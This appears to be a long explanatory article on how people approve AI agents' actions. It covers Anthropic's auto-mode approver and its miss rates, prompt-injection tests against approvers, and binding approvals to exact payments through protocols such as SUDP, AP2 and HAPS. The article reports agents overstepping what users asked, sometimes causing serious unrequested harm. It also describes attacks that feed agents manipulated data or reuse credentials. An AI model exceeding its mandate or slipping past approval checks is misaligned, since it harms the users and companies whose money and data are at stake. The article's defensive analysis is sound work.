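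Anthropic published error rates for the complete system on three sets of actions. The system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Because the last sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for its rate is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%.

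In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had correctly identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A model could misread Mara's Friday instruction in the same way.

The model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, far more than the testers did. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, about 5%, so adding their review would have helped very little. These commands were clearly dangerous, though, and the 17% miss rate on real cases is probably a better guide to how often the model misses subtle ones.

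Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign users to the modes at random, so differences between the users or their tasks could account for some of the gap.

Outside tests give a mixed picture. Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic improved the approver in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no approver, so the test is weak evidence of the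 approver's effect. With OpenAI's comparable feature, automatic review, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.8% of the time, compared with 19% without it. OpenAI has since replaced the version tested. Yan also cites AmPermBench, a test in which automated permission systems missed some cases where the agent exceeded deliberately ambiguous instructions.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually receives the refusal first, then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually. If the agent has no way to ask the user, the session ends instead. A similar arrangement would have protected Mara's company on Sunday only if the model had blocked the payment. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

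A model could screen requests and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. At Anthropic's error rates, it would flag about five of the 400 requests above, and roughly three of those five would be bad. Those rates are for shell commands, so the rates for payments could be quite different. But a person who received five requests, and knew that most were bad, would have much more reason to look closely than someone who received 400 and had never seen a bad one. The screening would be wasted if the person still approved 97% of the flagged requests out of habit.

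### A trial with planted requests

Whether companies should ask people to approve every action or only a short list of actions depends on how much better people check when they see fewer requests. A trial could measure this. Volunteers would use an agent for their own work over several weeks, and researchers would occasionally plant a wrong but harmless request, such as a payment to a changed account, which the system would block even if the volunteer approved it. The planted requests would have to describe their actions accurately, since a prompt can misdescribe an action and careful reading would not reveal the error.

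The researchers would randomly assign the volunteers to three groups. The software would ask the first group about every sensitive action and the second only about actions that a model considered risky. The third group would get no prompts and rely only on the model's own refusals. Every group would face the same planted requests, including some that the model had not considered risky, so that the researchers could count how many went through without anyone seeing them. They would also count the legitimate requests that people or the model refused, and measure the time people spent.

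With a short list, people see fewer prompts, and a larger share of those prompts are wrong. Two extra groups could separate these effects. One would receive few prompts, with wrong requests as rare as before, and the other would receive many prompts, with wrong requests more common. If the main problem is that wrong requests are rare, occasional test requests might keep people alert even if they still see many prompts. If it is the number of prompts, only sending fewer will help.

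About 140 people in each group, with one planted request per person, would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a catch rate of one half and one of two thirds at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers should place some of the planted requests late in the trial, after people have formed habits, and randomly assign volunteers to receive theirs early or late. They should also record what people do before they answer, because a volunteer who opens the supplier's record or makes a phone call has checked the request, whatever she then decides.

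## Is the action carried out the one that was approved?

Reading the approval request carefully helps Mara only if it describes the actual payment and that payment doesn't change afterwards. Suppose she rings the supplier on Sunday, learns that it has changed banks and approves the new account. The money could still go to a different account if the approval page copied its details from a message the agent wrote, while the proxy was holding a payment to another account. The same could happen if a second email arrives after she approves and leads the agent to change the account number.

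Transaction binding closes this gap by tying an approval to the exact details of one action, so that any change makes it void.

### Binding an approval to one payment

For Mara's payment, the process could have four steps:

1. The proxy that holds the company's bank token writes the payment down as a fixed record, with the payee, account number, amount, invoice number and an expiry time. The bank supplies a random number that works for one approval only.
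2. An approval page shows Mara the details from that record. The agent can change neither the record nor the page.
3. Mara approves with her passkey, and her phone signs a hash of the record and the random number. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Changing one digit of the account number produces a completely different hash.
4. The bank computes the hash again from the payment order it has received and checks the signature with Mara's public key. If everything matches and the random number is unused, it pays once and marks the approval as spent.

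The first step is harder than it looks, because every computer involved must write and read the record in exactly the same way. If one program reads "4.800" as four thousand eight hundred euros and another as four euros eighty, Mara can approve one amount and the bank can pay another. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a protocol of this kind, warns that such ambiguity defeats the binding however strong the hash is.

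### Text from the agent and text from the record

An agent that had accepted the invoice might ask Mara, "Familiar Supplier's invoice is due today. Shall I make the usual payment?" A page generated from the record would show her this:

```
Pay        4,800.00 EUR
To         Familiar Supplier Ltd
Account    NL00EXMP9876543210   NEW
On file    NL00EXMP0123456789
Invoice    2291
```

The agent's question leaves out the one fact the approver needs. In *What proof of human presence must mean*, Stéphane Gervais, who runs a technology company, argues that an agent may explain its recommendation, but the critical details should come from the same structured description that the executing service will enforce. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, also wants the screen to show which records the action affects and its consequences. The approver should be able to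 refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone else.

Structured details can still contain misleading text. A thief could enter his name on the invoice as "Familiar Supplier Ltd (account verified)", and an approval page that copied the field would display his claim as if the company had checked it. The page should take the name from the supplier records and label anything that comes only from the invoice.

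### The EU rule on dynamic linking

European banks already have to tie a customer's approval to a specific payment, under a rule called dynamic linking (Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389). The rule is part of the EU's requirements for strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two kinds of proof, such as a PIN and possession of a phone. Where dynamic linking applies, the payment provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

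The text does not specify what identifies a payee. *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, a 2019 entry in the European Banking Authority's public list of questions, concerns whether a code may depend on only part of the payee's identifier. In Mara's case, a code tied only to the name "Familiar Supplier Ltd" would remain valid if the account changed. A bank that wants to stop such a change has to tie the code to the whole account number.

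For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. Another question to the EBA describes the industry's concern that one batch file might contain thousands of account numbers. A hash can cover all of them, so software can detect a change anywhere in the file. But Mara could not read a thousand numbers, so her approval would be weak evidence that she intended to pay any particular payee.

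The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a Payment Services Regulation, intended to replace the directive behind these rules, kept the link to a specific amount and payee.

Dynamic linking is a good model for agents, but it needs extending. The rule refers to what the payer agreed to "when initiating the transaction", whereas Mara's agent initiates the payment and she sees it later. The rule also covers only payments, so somebody has to decide which details the approver of a deletion or a file transfer must see, and which changes should cancel the approval.

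### What a passkey signature proves

A valid passkey signature over the hash shows the bank that a key registered to Mara signed this exact record. The bank can also require evidence that her device checked a PIN or biometric, since WebAuthn distinguishes this from a simple touch. But neither the signature nor this evidence shows what her screen displayed.

A passkey signs a value that the web page passes to it. The phone's own prompt typically names the website and asks for a fingerprint, but doesn't show an account number. Malicious code in the approval page could therefore show Mara the account she had confirmed with the supplier while having her phone sign the hash of a payment to a thief. The bank's comparison would still succeed, because the signed record and the payment order would both name the thief's account.

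Yu and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the software displays the operation correctly. That software must be under the approver's control, show everything that matters and always display the same record in the same way. A signature cannot prove that the software meets these requirements.

With Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard in development, the browser rather than the merchant's page shows the payment details, and the bank checks that the signed details match the transaction it expects. According to Gervais, the specification explicitly discusses the case of a merchant who gives one amount to the bank and another to the browser. Mara no longer has to trust the merchant's page, but a compromised browser could still display one payment and sign another. The standard is still a Candidate Recommendation Draft, so it is less mature than WebAuthn Level 3, which the World Wide Web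 Consortium made a full Recommendation in August 2026.

### SUDP keeps the credential away from the agent

An agent that receives a reusable credential for one approved action can use it again without further approval. The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) addresses this by giving the credential to a custodian, such as a proxy, so that the agent can only propose operations.

A proposed operation *o* states what to do, who may carry it out, when the permission expires and how many times it may be used. The custodian issues a random number *r*, and Mara's device signs

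β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data, and the label marks the signature's purpose so that nobody can reuse it in another context. The custodian recomputes β from the operation it received and checks Mara's signature. It discards *r* even if a check fails.

When Mara approves, her device also derives a key that unlocks the stored bank credential. Someone who copied the custodian's storage would get only encrypted data. During the payment, the credential is readable in the custodian's memory, and Yu and colleagues rely on special hardware to protect it there.

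If Mara is asleep, the custodian can act only if she has already signed a standing grant. Yu and colleagues intend these grants for low-risk, repeated operations such as reading an inbox. The random number is valid for only minutes, so a request left open for 12 hours would need a new one when she answered.

The custodian presents an ordinary credential, so the bank can keep its existing API, which makes SUDP easier to adopt. But only the custodian refuses a changed payment, and the bank would still accept one from anyone else who held a valid token.

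### AP2 lets the agent sign within limits

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for shopping agents in 2025, and version 0.2 followed in April 2026. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy certain goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that it may pay for them. In their final, "closed" form, both contain a hash of the merchant-signed checkout, so neither is valid for a different basket.

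When the shopper is present, she sees and approves the final checkout on a "trusted surface", an interface that must not depend on a language model. The signature can come from her own credential or from an agent provider that the merchant and payment companies trust. A mandate can therefore count as hers even if she holds no signing key, but its value then depends on how well the provider recorded her decision.

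When she expects to be away, she approves "open" mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key and limits on the purchase. The agent later finds a basket and signs the closed mandates itself, and she isn't asked about the final details. The merchant checks the basket against her limits, and a "credential provider" checks the payment before it releases the means to pay.

In the terms used earlier, an open mandate is a grant and not an approval. Suppose the supplier sold through AP2, and Mara had signed an open mandate on Friday that limited the total but not the payee. The agent could then have paid the thief, and every signature would have been valid. If the mandate had listed the suppliers' accounts, the payment would have failed. Gervais wants records to show whether a person approved an action at the time or an earlier delegation covered it, because calling both "human-approved"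 hides the difference.

AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, to prevent one mandate from paying for several baskets. But the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker would ignore the rule, so merchants and payment companies have to keep track of what they have already accepted. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the security requirements it derives for the protocol.

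### HAPS adds a check for a living person

iProov, a company that sells face-verification software, published the experimental Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) in September 2026. As Biometric Update describes it in *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, HAPS binds a provider's statement that a person was present and approved to a machine-readable action. It does not prescribe how the provider must establish this.

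In October, iProov launched its own service based on the specification. When a company's policy software flags an action for approval, it holds the action and calls the service. The named approver sees the details and completes a face check, and iProov signs a credential that works once and only for that action. If the amount or destination changes, the credential no longer matches and the software blocks the action. If the approver is away, the action stays on hold.

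The company has to trust iProov's statement about Mara, because iProov signs it and she does not. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that iProov's chief technology officer, Dominic Forrest, defends the face check by arguing that a passkey alone cannot show whether a person or an agent gave the approval. He has a point if the passkey is stored in a password manager on a computer the agent controls, but his argument is weaker against a separate hardware key that somebody has to touch. A face check also does not correct a page that shows the wrong account number.

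| | SUDP | AP2, version 0.2 | HAPS as iProov runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the final details | The approver's own device | The shopper or a trusted agent provider if she is present, otherwise the agent | iProov, after a face check |
| Who verifies them | The custodian that holds the credential | The merchant and the payment companies | The software that holds the action |
| What happens if the person is absent | The action waits, unless a standing grant covers it | The agent can buy within limits she approved earlier | The action waits |
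| Evidence so far | The designers' own proofs and reference software | Outside analyses and a research testbed | A commercial service, described by its maker |

### Specifications and tested systems

Yu and colleagues prove that SUDP meets six of their seven security requirements under standard assumptions. The seventh, protecting the credential in memory, requires special hardware. Their reference software adds less than a millisecond to each call, a small delay compared with waiting for a person's approval.

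AP2 has had more outside scrutiny. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. They listed 48 threats, rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment, and covered those eight in five demonstration attacks. Without forging a mandate, an attacker can manipulate the product data or tool results that reach the agent before anyone signs, so that a valid mandate describes the wrong purchase. The demonstrations show that such attacks are feasible, but not how often they would succeed against a commercial system.

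In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for sequences of events that break a stated rule, such as the rule that a single credential must not cause several payments. They examined 86 cases across four protocols, including AP2. Forty-six reproduced known problems or served to calibrate the models, and the other 40 were new inconsistencies. The recurring problem was that each participant could follow its own rules while the purchase as a whole departed from what the user had authorised. The team found the 40 inconsistencies in models, and validated ten representative ones with working code or other executable tests.

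Wide use did not rule out such problems. x402, a protocol for paying through ordinary web requests, reportedly handled more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period, and Jiang and colleagues evaluated new findings in three of its implementations.

HAPS is at an earlier stage. iProov released only partial reference software with the specification and invited criticism. Biometric Update's *iProov brings liveness proof to AI agent authorization with HAPS implementation* reports that the October service works with the policy software Cerbos and a gateway for agents. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes two competing products. Hypr's AgentPass prompts a supervisor to approve sensitive operations with a passkey, and Proof's x401 sends the receiving service signed evidence of the terms a person approved. The claims for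 all of these products come from the companies that sell them.

A common standard is still some way off. Work on AP2 is moving to groups at the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. In the alliance's announcement of its work on agents, a supporter from its board says the hard problem is linking human intent to agent action, not developing new cryptographic building blocks.

### From one summary to any email

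An approval can also lose its limits when software translates it into another form. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The company's policy records both the content and the recipient correctly, but when the system issues a credential for the mail service, it reduces the policy to a general permission to send mail. The agent can then send the summary to Bob, or a different document to Alice, and the mail service will accept the message because the credential is genuine.

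Zhou and Zhang express the missing requirement as a condition:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

The credentials and checks that put an approved policy into practice must allow only what the policy permits. P is the policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks. E(M(P)) is everything they allow to happen. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, for instance by establishing that a certain address belongs to Alice. ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits.

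In the mail case, ⟦P⟧ contains one effect, sending S to Alice. The left side also contains sending S to Bob, so the condition fails. The company can make it hold by having the mail service, or a proxy in front of it, check the recipient and content. Mara's bank token fails in the same way if her approval of one payment becomes the scope "payments:write".

A system that blocks all mail satisfies the condition, so a company also has to check that permitted work gets through. The condition is reliable only if α is accurate. If the directory lists a thief's address as Alice's, mail to the thief looks permitted once α translates it.

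Software can test the condition automatically if the policy and each tool's effects are written in a sufficiently restricted logical language, the translation misses no possible effect, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an "effect contract" that describes what it may read, send and change. Someone would have to keep these contracts up to date, because a mail tool that began forwarding copies to an outside service would create a new disclosure even if its name and inputs stayed the same.

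### Expiry and changed terms

An approval needs a time limit separate from the 12 hours Mara has to answer. If she approves an order at nine on Sunday evening, the company may want the bank to accept it only within the next few minutes, so that the approval can't still be used on Tuesday. Tsipursky suggests five minutes for a narrowly defined action. The bank should check the limit when it accepts the order, because a check by the proxy would not cover delays between the proxy and the bank.

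The terms of a transaction can change within minutes of its approval. In Tsipursky's example, an employee approves a purchase of machinery, and two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. The system should cancel the approval and ask her again.

Tsipursky would require a new approval after "material" changes, but comparing hashes doesn't show whether a change is material. Correcting a spelling in a delivery note voids the approval, just as changing the account number does. The designer can leave unimportant fields out of the signed record, or have the approver sign a limit, such as "up to 4,800 euros". Both options give the agent some freedom, so the approval page has to show what may still change.

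A refusal should be as final as a used approval. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted as a standard, makes an authorisation permanently unusable once someone has used or refused it. This stops an agent from reviving a request that Mara has refused, but not from making a new one for the same invoice. The draft also bars whoever starts an action from approving it.

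### Retries after a timeout

Suppose the proxy sends the approved payment and the connection fails before the bank replies. The money may or may not have moved. If the proxy asks Mara to approve again, the new approval will have a new random number and a valid signature, and the bank may pay the invoice twice. Making approvals single-use doesn't prevent this, because each payment has its own approval.

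The proxy should therefore check the original order's status with the bank before requesting anything from Mara. Resending the order under the same identifier may prevent a second payment, but Zhou and Zhang point out that a service can prevent the duplicate without reporting whether the first payment succeeded.

In SUDP, this problem arises at the custodian. A single-use grant is used up when the custodian first accepts it, even if the payment then fails to reach the bank. This is the safer way to fail, but Mara may have to approve the same payment again. Before she does, the custodian must make sure the original did not go through.

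### Revocation once a request has been sent

Whether Mara can stop the payment depends on how far it has got. While the proxy is holding the order, she can withdraw her approval and the proxy can delete the order. Once the bank has the order, it is too late to withdraw approval. Somebody has to ask the bank to cancel the payment, and the bank may be unable to. After the money has arrived, the company has to try to recover it.

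A disclosure is even harder to reverse. If the agent has already sent the summary to Bob, changing its permissions will not remove the copy from his mailbox. After a timeout, the outcome may also be unknown, so Zhou and Zhang advise keeping a record of the request and its authorisation. If a "revoke" button showed only a success message at this point, it would be misleading, because the payment might already have gone through.

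### The account number changes after Mara's approval

At nine on Sunday evening, Mara approves the payment to the account that the supplier confirmed by phone. Ten minutes later, before the proxy has sent the order, another email arrives. It claims to come from the supplier and gives a "corrected" account number. The agent accepts it, and a fault in the proxy lets the agent change the order. The bank now compares the two versions:

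```
            Approved               Received
amount      4800.00 EUR            4800.00 EUR
account     NL00EXMP9876543210     NL00EXMP5550001112
invoice     2291                   2291

hash        7c1e...                b94a...
```

The hashes (invented for this example) differ, so Mara's signature does not cover the order. The bank must refuse it, even though the token is valid, the amount is right and Mara approved a payment for this invoice. The proxy should then stop the task and report the attempted change. It may send Mara a new request, but it should show her both account numbers and tell her that the details changed after she approved the payment.

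The bank can do this only if it has Mara's public key and a record that she may approve such payments, and requires a signature for them. An API that requires only a valid token will pay the thief. With SUDP, the custodian would reject the order. This protects the company as long as every payment goes through the custodian and the custodian works correctly.

### What binding costs

The bank would have to add the signature to its API, decide which details the signature must cover and record which approvals have been used. Every other service with sensitive actions would have to do the same for its own operations. A proxy spares them this work, but the services would still accept tokens without proof of approval. A company might reasonably start with a proxy and press its bank to make the changes, since a mistake there would cost the most.

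If Mara's phone holds the only key that can approve payments, losing it on Friday could stop payments all weekend. A second hardware key in the office would help. SUDP allows for this, since each registered device can unlock the stored credentials by itself. If all the devices were lost, the company would have to get new credentials from the bank. Recovery should not go through the mailbox, because the agent can read it. Gervais accepts that people need a fallback, but wants it to have controls that suit the action.

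Strict binding also creates more approval requests, because each changed detail needs a new decision. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, warned at an industry conference in 2026 that policies for agents must avoid "consent exhaustion". If invoices often change slightly after approval, Mara may get used to approving the second version without reading it, which would help a thief who changed the account number.

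Finally, Mara may approve the wrong payment. If she doesn't ring the supplier and signs a payment to the thief's account, the record, the signature and the payment will all match, and the bank will send the money. The signed record may then count against her company, as good evidence that an authorised employee approved that account. AP2's designers intend mandates to serve as evidence in disputes. At the same conference, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that legal protection against fraudulent online purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules, but Mara is paying by bank transfer.
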